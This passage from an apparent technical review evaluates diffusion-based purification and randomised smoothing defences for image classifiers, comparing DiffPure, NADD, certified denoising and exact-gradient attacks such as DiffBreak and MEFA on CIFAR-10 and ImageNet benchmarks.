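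*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) quotes a version of this formula, with the incoming image in place of u, as the standard argument for such defences, and disputes it. The formula contains no class label, so it doesn't favour a nearby natural image of the right class over one of the wrong class. It also assumes an exact score, but s_θ is a neural network whose output an attacker can manipulate. Later attacks with exact gradients considerably lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy.

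### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues argue that t* must be neither too small nor too large. They prove that the distributions of noised clean images and noised adversarial images become more alike as t rises, so enough noise will remove the effect of any perturbation. But noise also erases the features that distinguish one class from another, and the model may turn an image of a horse into a realistic image of a deer. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified and the clean image, and the bound grows with t*.

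Neither theorem determines the best t*. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing. At t* = 0.1, one of the bound's terms is already more than seven times the length of the largest permitted ℓ∞ perturbation.

The noise also hides much less than the first theorem suggests. At t* = 0.1, noising turns an image into a cloud of possible images with a standard deviation of 0.17 in every direction. If a copy of the image carries a full-budget perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, the centres of the two clouds are about ten standard deviations apart, so the clouds barely overlap. Someone who knew the perturbation could almost always tell whether a noisy image contained it. DiffPure can therefore work at this budget only if the score model removes the perturbation as if it were noise.

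In Nie and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy under a BPDA attack from 77.43% to 81.40%.

For much larger photographs of faces, attacked with a budget of 16/255, DiffPure used diffusion times of 0.4 and 0.5. Larger pictures tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but subtle features are still lost first. Raising the diffusion time from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced clean accuracy by only 0.1 points for a classifier that detects glasses, but by 2.2 points for one that detects smiles.

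### Expectation over transformation

Because DiffPure draws new noise on every run, an attacker needs EOT. The method comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which introduced it to make 3D objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The attacker raises the average loss over the random draws r:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g(x,r)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x L(f(g(x,r_n)),y)$$

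For a 3D object, r is the viewpoint, and for DiffPure it is all the noise that the purifier g draws, at the start and in the reverse steps. A perturbation fitted to one draw may fail on the next, but an attack that uses the average is more likely to find one that works on most draws. The random error in the average is proportional to 1/√N, so using 20 draws instead of one reduces it to 22% of its size but takes 20 times the computation. Nie and colleagues used 20 draws and found that robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks levelled off at 5 draws.

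Each of these gradients has to pass through 100 reverse steps, and ordinary backpropagation would store the network's internal values for all of them. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation from the purified image back to t* and recomputes the intermediate images along the way, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is approximate because the recomputed images differ slightly from the originals. They checked the method on a one-dimensional normal distribution, where the correct gradient is known, and the error shrank as the step size decreased. That example has an exact formula for the score, so it doesn't test gradients through a large network.

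### The original results

The table gives Nie and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy is measured on the whole test set, and the other figures are measured on 512 images.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.02% |
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.58% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 85.42% |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack with EOT and adjoint gradients | 70.64% |

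In the paper's comparison, the best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra training data had 65.24% robust accuracy. The standard error of these figures is about two percentage points with 512 images. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 67.79% clean and 40.93% robust accuracy.

DiffPure's advantage was clearest against attacks not used in adversarial training. One network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, but only 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1 and 4.8% under StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of recolouring them. DiffPure, without training for any of the three attacks, kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% respectively.

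Another experiment raises doubts about the explanation. The reverse process has a deterministic version that, in theory, gives the same distribution of images at every noise level. Using it raised clean accuracy slightly, to 90.79%, but lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. If the defence worked mainly by projecting images onto the manifold, the two versions should be about equally robust. Nie and colleagues think the extra randomness in the standard version makes it truly more robust. The randomness may also have made the attack's gradients worse, and their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

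DiffPure is slow. Purifying and classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 10.6 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.055 seconds for classification alone.

### NADD and much higher noise

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, argue that DiffPure adds too little noise. Their defence uses noise with a standard deviation of 16 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. On that scale, DiffPure's noise at t* = 0.1 is about 0.34. Hardly anything of the image survives a level of 16, so NADD reintroduces the incoming image x during the reverse process. If an ordinary reverse step leads to x̃, NADD continues from

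$$(1-w)\,\tilde{x}+w\,(x+u)$$

where u has a random direction and a random length between two limits. Nguyen and colleagues call this the ring proximity correction, since x + u lies in a ring-shaped region around x. They want the result to be close enough to x to keep its class, but not so close that the perturbation returns. The weight w shrinks as the noise level falls, and the correction stops altogether at a level of about 0.585. NADD also adds extra noise during the reverse steps.

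The displacement u can cancel little of the perturbation. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the maximum length that worked best for u was between 0.4 and 1.0, while a full-budget perturbation has length 3.5 on the same scale. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any given perturbation. The target x + u therefore contains almost the whole perturbation, and robust accuracy was close to zero when they ran the correction to the end.

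The uncorrected last part must therefore do much of the purifying, and it starts from a noise level less than twice DiffPure's. Even so, raising the initial noise level from 0.5 to 16 improved robust accuracy and hardly changed clean accuracy.

NADD had 90.22% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, with full gradients and 20 EOT draws on 512 images, it kept 71.09% under AutoAttack but only 59.52% under a 200-step PGD attack. The lower figure is the better measure of robustness, and it is well below the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which the October review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) still ranks as the best.

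Nguyen and colleagues also claim a record for NADD on ImageNet, with 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.1 points more than the best earlier purifier in their table. But the adversarially trained networks in their comparison reach at most 39.11%, and Räber and colleagues measured 65.12% under PGD at the same budget for a much stronger adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was more than 11 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, so its ImageNet figure may also be too high. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically for NADD to future work.

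The gain in speed is more certain. NADD takes 29 steps and 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware.

### A vote with a guarantee

Noise can also support a mathematical proof of robustness. In randomised smoothing, the defender classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and that a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, where p is above one half. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) established that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

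$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the movement. That boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. After a movement of length d towards it, the winning label still has a share of

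$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

which reaches one half when d = R. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.4 can lower the share from 90% to 68% at worst. Any real classifier does at least as well.

The proof makes no assumptions about manifolds, gradients or the attacker's skill, but it gives a useful radius only if the classifier is usually right on very noisy images, which ordinary classifiers are not. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, solved this by denoising each copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together, so a poor denoiser reduces p and the radius, but the guarantee still holds.

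To use the diffusion model, they find the time t at which its noise matches σ:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

with σ measured on the model's own pixel scale. They multiply the noisy copy by √α, run the denoiser once and pass the result to the classifier.

A single pass gives a blurry picture because the denoiser returns an average of possible originals. The full random reverse process gives sharper pictures but invents details, some of which belong to another class. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra random steps lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. The randomness that seemed to protect DiffPure therefore hurts certified denoising, where only the classifier's accuracy matters.

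More denoising steps can help if they add no noise. A deterministic sampler that runs the denoiser 35 times raised a ResNet's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0%.

Carlini and colleagues also asked why a diffusion model works better than a purpose-built denoiser. Training on a range of noise levels evidently improves accuracy at a single level. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a denoiser trained only at that noise level gave 60.1% accuracy, while the same kind of model gave 68.1% when trained on three levels and 72.3% when trained on the full range.

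### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least the stated size. It is a lower bound on true robustness, unlike accuracy under attack. The table gives Carlini and colleagues' results on ImageNet by ℓ2 radius. Their classifier had 88.6% accuracy on noise-free images, and they used 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 test images.

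| | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier method | – | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The zeros occur because the number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 agree, the defender can conclude only that p is above about 0.9993, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, so the radius can be at most 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy.

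Carlini and colleagues write that their method beats all earlier ones up to a radius of 2, but their table shows earlier work doing slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0. At a radius of 3, their method is ten points behind. They suspect that the denoiser generates features of other classes when the noise is very strong.

On CIFAR-10, the method achieved certified accuracy of 76.7% at a radius of 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised these figures to 79.3%, 65.5% and 35.5%. The best earlier results were 74.9%, 63.4% and 39.8%. The gain might come from the classifier's training on a larger collection of photographs, but a ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% at 0.5 after the same fine-tuning.

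Later work has improved on this, though the size of the improvement is hard to judge. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier to handle errors in the denoiser's noise estimate, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports gains over Carlini and colleagues' method at every radius on CIFAR-10, the largest being 6.4 points at radius 0.5. It also reports better results on ImageNet, but there it tested the older method with a classifier that had 81.35% accuracy instead of 88.6%.

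The methods in two 2026 papers do not surpass the diffusion denoiser on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster and beats every other method in its comparison except those that use diffusion models. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* claims higher certified accuracy than its baselines, but its 32.7% at a radius of 1.5 is below the diffusion denoiser's 38.1% from 2022.

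### What an ℓ2 radius covers

Gaussian noise naturally gives guarantees in ℓ2, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that other noise distributions suit other norms. An ℓ2 radius covers very little of the usual ℓ∞ threat. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√3,072, or about 55.4ε. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers every ℓ∞ attack only up to ε = 0.009, or about 2.3/255. It also covers changes of up to 8/255 if they are confined to about 250 of the values.

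The usual budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. Certifying that radius with σ = 1.0 requires a vote share of at least 96%, but at this noise level Carlini and colleagues' classifier was right on only 49.5% of CIFAR-10 images before any attack, and its certified accuracy can only be lower. DiffPure adds less noise at t* = 0.1, so even a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies would certify a radius of only about 0.65. The smoothing theorem therefore cannot support DiffPure's results at 8/255.

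The gap widens with image size. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of only a third of one colour step.

### The cost of sampling

To certify an image, the defender must estimate p from many noisy copies. For CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. Their system processed 825 copies a second on one graphics card, so each image took about two minutes and the 10,000 test images would take two weeks. For ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per copy, so certifying one image with about 10,000 copies takes about four hours. A defender who only wants a label can take a vote over far fewer copies, but gets no certified radius.

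The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because p is an estimate. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and describes even that as too high where security is critical. Reducing the rate further would take still more copies.

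## Diffusion purification under exact-gradient attacks

Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under attacks that used approximate gradients. Every denoising step is differentiable, so exact gradients exist, but computing them in the usual way takes more memory than a graphics card has. Later teams found ways around this limit, and their attacks at the same budget of 8/255 reduced DiffPure's accuracy to less than 50%, and to less than 20% under the strictest way of counting errors.

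### Storing images instead of activations

Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure's 100 denoising steps stores the score model's activations (the outputs of all its layers) for every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a purifier that takes 1,500 steps. Beyond 150 steps, ordinary backpropagation for a single CIFAR-10 image exceeded the memory of a 16-gigabyte card.

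Checkpointing stores images instead of activations. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and keeps only the image at each step and the noise that the step added. A hundred CIFAR-10 images take up little more than a megabyte. The attacker then works backwards from the last step. For a step that turned the image x_t into x_{t−Δ}, they reload x_t, run this one step again with its activations recorded, and compute

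$$\nabla_{x_t}L=\nabla_{x_t}\big\langle x_{t-\Delta},\,v\big\rangle,\qquad v=\nabla_{x_{t-\Delta}}L$$

Here v is the gradient already found for the step's output, held constant, and the angle brackets denote the inner product of the two arrays. The attacker then discards the activations and repeats this for the preceding step, and so on back to the incoming image. Memory holds the activations of only one step at a time, and the result equals the ordinary gradient apart from rounding. Every step runs twice, which roughly doubled the running time in Du and colleagues' test.

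### The first re-evaluations

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a shorter version of the purifier to craft the attack instead. Their surrogate attack replaces the 100 steps of length 0.001 with, for example, 10 steps of length 0.01, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. It computes exact gradients for this slightly different purifier, then tests the resulting image on the original. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, report that Lee and Kim estimated DiffPure's robust accuracy at 46.84% and that a later team estimated it at 45.83%.

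DiffAttack, by Kang, Song and Li, adds a loss at each denoising step that rises as the intermediate image moves away from its counterpart in the noising process. This is meant to disrupt purification early instead of relying only on a loss at the final output. Kang, Song and Li reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under this attack. When Du and colleagues purified DiffAttack's adversarial images again with fresh noise, accuracy was 55.49% on one draw and 61.57% when they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 draws. They warn that stopping an attack at the first wrong prediction can overstate its success, because an unlucky draw of noise may have caused that error.

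DiffHammer assumes that the purifier's random paths fall into vulnerable and invulnerable groups, and that gradients from the invulnerable group misdirect the attack. It also introduces a stricter test, which purifies the image ten times at every attack step and counts the attack as successful if any of the ten results is misclassified. The test is meant to represent an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, as with login attempts, until the system blocks them.

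### Errors in supposedly exact gradients

Kassis and colleagues report faults in all earlier checkpointing code and offer a corrected version in their toolkit, DiffBreak. The subtlest fault is that the backward pass, which must rerun each step at exactly the time t used in the forward pass, calls the score model at slightly different times. This happens when code overlooks that a common software library stores t in a different number format. The differences accumulate, and for one CIFAR-10 image the resulting error was over 90% of the true gradient's length at t* = 0.03 and reached 100% at DiffPure's t* = 0.1.

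They take the 100% error to mean that the faulty gradient is nearly perpendicular to the true one. That doesn't follow, because a perpendicular gradient of equal length would give an error of 141%, while a gradient of zero would give exactly 100%. An error this large would still weaken an attack badly, but they say only that earlier attacks "likely" used the library, so it is uncertain how much the library weakened them.

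DiffHammer's code contained a different mismatch. It ran the purifier forwards in steps of 0.001, then computed gradients for steps of 0.01, starting from the images that the short steps had produced. The resulting gradients match neither the real purifier nor Lee and Kim's surrogate.

Gradients are also unreliable when averaged over too few random draws. Earlier attacks used 10 to 20, but in Kassis and colleagues' test the variation between repeated estimates kept falling until about 64 draws. Their code runs the draws in parallel and can handle 128, although most of their CIFAR-10 attacks used 10 so that they could compare them with DiffHammer's.

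Two further corrections matter mainly for guided purifiers such as GDMP, which pulls the image back towards the incoming one at each denoising step. The incoming image affects the output both as the starting point and as the guide, but earlier code computed the gradient only through the starting point. The pull is a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. If the guidance also uses random numbers, the backward pass must reuse the same ones. DiffPure doesn't need this, because its noise is only added and so doesn't change the derivative of each step.

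The largest correction was to the results for MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from pure noise and uses the input image only as a guide. An attack that doesn't compute gradients through this guidance gets no gradient for the input image. The MimicDiffusion paper reported robust accuracy of 92.67% and 92.26% for two classifiers. With the missing gradients included and a majority vote over 128 draws, accuracy was 25.78% and 27.73%.

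### Three ways to score a random defence

A purifier that draws noise may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose that each purification of an attacked image leads to an error with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the image counts as correctly classified is then

$$1-p,\qquad (1-p)^N,\qquad \Pr\big[\operatorname{Bin}(N,p)\le N/2\big]$$

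for a single draw, for the rule that any error among N draws counts as a failure, and for a majority vote. Bin(N, p) is the number of errors in N draws. The table gives values for N = 10, with ties counted as correct.

| Error probability per draw | One draw | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.6% | 83% |
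| 0.6 | 40% | 0.01% | 37% |

With an error probability of 0.1, the same defence has an accuracy of 90%, 35% or over 99.9%, depending on how its draws are scored. Majority voting improves accuracy when the error probability is below one half, and accuracy approaches 100% as the number of draws grows. If the error probability is above one half, voting lowers accuracy, which falls towards 0% with more draws.

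The right rule depends on how people use the system. Someone sending spam or phishing pictures can retry freely, so a single failure of the defence may be enough. If the system classifies each image once and the attacker has one attempt, the one-draw figure applies. The defender can also vote over several purifications, but at the speed Nie and colleagues reported, ten purifications of a small CIFAR-10 image would take almost two minutes if run one after another.

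### DiffBreak's results

Kassis and colleagues tested AutoAttack's ℓ∞ attack on 256 random test images from CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 256 from ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255. When the attack ran for ten steps and the final image was purified once, DiffPure had 48.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study by Yiming Liu and colleagues. The stricter tests used up to 100 attack steps and a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16. The table gives robust accuracy for two purifiers. All attacks in the table except BPDA used the corrected gradients.

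| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| Exact gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The choice of gradient matters most under majority voting, where DiffPure's accuracy is nearly twice as high against BPDA as against exact gradients. The table also helps to explain an odd result in the DiffHammer study, whose full-gradient attack left DiffPure with 36.91% accuracy under the worst-of-ten rule. BPDA reduced accuracy further, even though it is a crude approximation, which suggests that something was wrong with the full gradients.

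The worst-of-ten figure needs careful reading because the attack purifies the image ten times at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error. An image may therefore have to be classified correctly after each of 1,000 purifications. If each purification had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an error, 63% of images would be misclassified at least once.

Some of those failures would occur without an attack. On unaltered images, Du and colleagues measured 89.00% accuracy for DiffPure on one draw and 93.33% after averaging over 50. At least four of the eleven percentage points of one-draw error therefore fall on images that averaging gets right, and a rule that fails an image for any error in many draws would fail many of these. Kassis and colleagues list the 17.19% beside a clean accuracy of 89.06%, almost exactly DiffPure's usual one-draw figure. If they measured clean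 accuracy on one draw, part of the apparent fall from 89% to 17% comes from switching to a harsher rule.

Kassis and colleagues regard DiffAttack's and DiffHammer's additions as useless or harmful once the gradients are correct. The evidence under majority voting mostly supports them. DiffHammer did much worse than the plain attack on GDMP, and DiffAttack did worse on an ImageNet classifier, leaving accuracy at 42.21% compared with 32.81% for the plain attack. But under the worst-of-ten rule, for which its developers designed it, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's accuracy by seven points more than the plain attack did. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. Seven points is 18 of 256 images, more than twice the standard error of the difference, so DiffHammer may have a real advantage under that rule.

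On ImageNet, DiffPure with a WideResNet-50-2 classifier had 77.02% clean accuracy and 29.69% robust accuracy by majority of eight draws. Under the worst-of-eight rule, robust accuracy was 12.11%.

### MEFA's results

Du and colleagues finish the attack and save the adversarial image before purifying it with fresh noise for scoring. This removes the bias towards lucky draws and lets them change the number of purifications without repeating an attack that takes 18 minutes per image. Their CIFAR-10 test uses 510 images, the smaller classifier WideResNet-28-10, and 100 attack steps with 20 EOT draws each. In the table, "50 draws" means that they average the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications and take the highest-scoring class.

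| Purifier | Clean, 50 draws | BPDA, 50 draws | Exact gradients, 1 draw | Exact gradients, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| Discrete-time diffusion | 92.94% | 76.47% | 40.20% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based | 85.69% | 49.80% | 7.84% | 6.08% |

The figures for DiffPure agree well with those of Kassis and colleagues. The two studies found accuracies of 45.69% and 48.05% with one draw, and 42.75% and 39.45% with several. The standard errors are about two and three points respectively, and the classifiers and scoring differ. Lee and Kim's 46.84% is also close to the one-draw figures, so there is little doubt that DiffPure's one-draw accuracy is at most in the middle forties at this budget.

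Averaging over more draws lowered DiffPure's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but raised it against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, from 70.00% to 77.65%. Both changes follow from the scoring formulas. The ℓ∞ attack makes most draws fail for most of the images it affects, so the averaged prediction is usually wrong too. The weaker ℓ2 attack often causes errors in only a minority of draws, which averaging can correct. Averaging also makes measurements more stable. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one draw and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50 draws.

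### An exact gradient that an attacker cannot use

The energy-based purifier shows that an exact gradient is not always enough. It uses a network U that assigns a low energy to natural images and a high energy to others, and it moves the incoming image downhill in many small, noisy steps:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x)+\eta z$$

where η sets the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. To differentiate through this step, the attacker needs the second derivatives of U. The original network used leaky ReLU activations, which consist of two straight lines and so have a second derivative of zero wherever one exists. The exact derivative of each step is then the identity matrix, and the exact-gradient attack becomes the same as BPDA.

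Du and colleagues therefore trained a new version of U with a smooth activation function, and the 6.08% is this version's accuracy under full gradients. It had 49.80% under BPDA, so full gradients lowered its accuracy by almost 44 points. Du and colleagues present the effect as the difference between 54.90% and 6.08%, but the 54.90% is the original purifier's accuracy under BPDA in its developers' test. Du and colleagues measured 53.5% for the original, so the smooth version behaves much like it. An attacker could compute perturbations on the smooth version and use them against the original, much as Räber and colleagues took gradients for one codec from an imitation of it. The original seems unlikely to keep an accuracy near 54% against such an attack.

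### Attacks with a perceptual limit

Kassis and colleagues also report near-zero accuracy for DiffPure with majority voting, but under a different threat model. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a chain of learned filters that spread each change over neighbouring pixels. These smooth changes survive the purifier's noise better than fine patterns do. The attack has no ℓ∞ budget, but it keeps the altered image within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, which measures the distance between the features that a trained network computes for the two images. LPIPS tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do.

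With 128 draws on CIFAR-10, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 2.73% and 3.13% for the two classifiers. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0.00% for all three classifiers tested. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure reached only 0.78% on CIFAR-10. The attack is a serious problem for anyone who needs protection against all changes that people would overlook. But because it may alter individual pixels by far more than 8/255, its results can't replace the 39.45% and 42.75% measured at that limit. They also don't show that adversarial training alone would do better.

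### What DiffBreak's theorem establishes

Kassis and colleagues explain DiffPure's failure with a theorem stating that an adaptive attack modifies the score model's parameters so that the purifier produces adversarial images. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the attacker changes only the image and the model's weights stay fixed. They write the parameters as θ_x to express that the score model's output depends on the image x.

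The proof contains a narrower result. Let Q(x) be the probability that the system misclassifies x, let p(u | x) be the density of purified images u that x can lead to, and let f_y be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. In simplified form, the proof shows that

$$\nabla Q(x)=\int\big(1-f_y(u)\big)\,\nabla_x\,p(u\mid x)\,du=-\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_y(g(x,r))\big]$$

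where g is the purifier and r its random numbers. The expression on the right is what an attacker estimates with EOT and exact gradients, so the estimate is correct on average.

In the middle expression, the classifier supplies fixed weights, and only the distribution of purified images changes with x. Kassis and colleagues conclude from this that the attack targets the score model rather than the classifier. But the right-hand expression is equal to the middle one and differentiates through the classifier as well, so we can't tell from the theorem which model is at fault. Orthogonal projection onto a flat subspace, for example, has no flaws to exploit, but an attacker can still push a point across the decision boundary by moving it within the subspace. The classifier is at fault in that case, yet the theorem would describe the attack just as well as one that made the score model generate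 an unnatural image.

The proof also does not establish how far Q can rise within the budget. The equation holds for a robust system too, whose gradient would be real but too small to help an attacker. Only the experiments provide evidence that small perturbations defeat DiffPure and that DiffAttack's and DiffHammer's additions are unnecessary. Finding out whether the purified images are unnatural would require examining the images, for example by asking people to label them.

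### Distance, compression and randomness

Liu and Wei found that purification usually moves an attacked image farther from the clean image. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255 had an average Euclidean length of 1.08. After purification, the average distance from the clean image was 3.64 with a standard diffusion sampler and 2.81 with a deterministic one. Structural similarity also fell from 0.97 to 0.80 with the standard sampler, so the images looked more different too. The same happened with other attacks, with random noise and on ImageNet.

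This rules out the simplest account of the defence, that it undoes the perturbation and recovers the original. It also rules out nearest-point projection onto a manifold that contains the clean image, since the projected image would be at most twice the perturbation's length, or about 2.15, from the clean image. But a greater distance isn't necessarily harmful, since a random displacement usually affects a classifier much less than a deliberate one. The defence's success depends on how much of the attacker's influence remains in the purified image.

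Liu and Wei measured this by purifying many slightly altered versions of an image, each at a distance of about 1.00 from the original, with the same random noise. The results lay within a radius of 0.24. When they varied the noise and kept the image the same, the radius was 3.28. DiffPure therefore shrinks most small differences between inputs to about a quarter of their length, but also adds a much larger random displacement.

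A projector should achieve this shrinkage, since orthogonal projection onto a flat subspace of about 177 dimensions would shorten random differences by the same factor. But Liu and Wei find that purification largely preserves perturbations along the image manifold. They also find that the amount of compression predicts how robust a diffusion purifier is once its randomness is fixed. Purification does bring the distribution of images closer to that of clean images, but the closeness of the match does not consistently predict robustness.

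Part of DiffPure's measured robustness disappears when the attacker knows the random numbers in advance. In a test by Yiming Liu and colleagues, accuracy fell to 16.8% under this condition. Other teams measured about 46% when the attacker lacked this knowledge, so roughly 30 points depend on the randomness. This estimate is approximate because the two figures come from different studies.

Liu and Wei attribute the second part to gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients), which averaging over draws fails to remove. A perturbation that suits the attacker's draws has a somewhat different direction from the one that would work best for the draw at test time. This is a real obstacle if the defender draws fresh random numbers for each image and keeps them secret, as the usual white-box assumption allows. There may be no single perturbation within the budget that works for most draws of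 a given image. The 30 points are then partly real protection and partly a weakness of current attacks, in proportions that nobody has measured. The protection shrinks under the worst-of-N rule, because the attacker needs only one favourable draw.

The test with known random numbers also helps explain why Nie and colleagues found the deterministic sampler much less robust than the random one. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) quotes Yiming Liu and colleagues' accuracy as 4.98% for a deterministic sampler and 16.8% for the random one. Some of the random sampler's advantage therefore remains even when the attacker can predict every number it draws.

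### What remains of the defence

DiffPure keeps about 40% accuracy under the best attacks at 8/255 when the defender votes or averages over draws. Its classifier was never trained on adversarial examples and would have close to 0% accuracy on its own. Over 50 draws, DiffPure has 93.33% clean and 42.75% robust accuracy, comparable to the 87.14% and 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. DiffPure also keeps 77.65% accuracy against the ℓ2 attack without any change to the system.

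The image model evidently contributes to this robustness. Du and colleagues replaced the discrete-time purifier's CIFAR-10 model with one trained on photographs of food. Clean accuracy over 50 draws fell from 90.79% to 82.75%, and robust accuracy fell from 35.48% to 7.65%. With a model trained on CINIC-10, a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, robust accuracy was 37.89%. If random noise were the only source of protection, the choice of training pictures should have mattered much less.

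DiffPure is harder to justify when adversarial training is possible. The best adversarially trained network has 73.71% robust accuracy at the same budget, has clean accuracy no lower than DiffPure's, and needs only one forward pass per image. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 22% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2 at 4/255, on 100 images each. Both are far below the 65.12% that Räber and colleagues measured for a strong adversarially trained network. DiffPure makes most sense for someone who can't retrain the classifier and has the compute to purify each image many times.

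### PurSAMERE and the return of BPDA

Hoang and colleagues respond to the problem of randomness with a deterministic purifier. PurSAMERE searches near the incoming image for one that a denoiser D_σ, trained for noise of standard deviation σ, reconstructs well:

$$R(x;\sigma)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big\|x-D_\sigma(x+\sigma\xi)\big\|_2^2$$

Here ξ is Gaussian noise. For small σ, and with s = ∇ log p for the density p of natural images, R is approximately

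$$d+\sigma^2\|s(x)\|_2^2+2\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x)$$

where d is the number of pixel values. The second term is smallest where the density is level, at a peak, a trough or a saddle. The third adds up the curvature of log p in all directions and is negative at peaks, so minimising R favours images that are more probable than all their neighbours. At each of 232 noise levels, the purifier first looks for a nearby point where R is higher and uses the gradient from there, which steers it away from narrow dips that may only reflect errors in the score model. The random numbers ξ come from a fixed list that the attacker is assumed to know.

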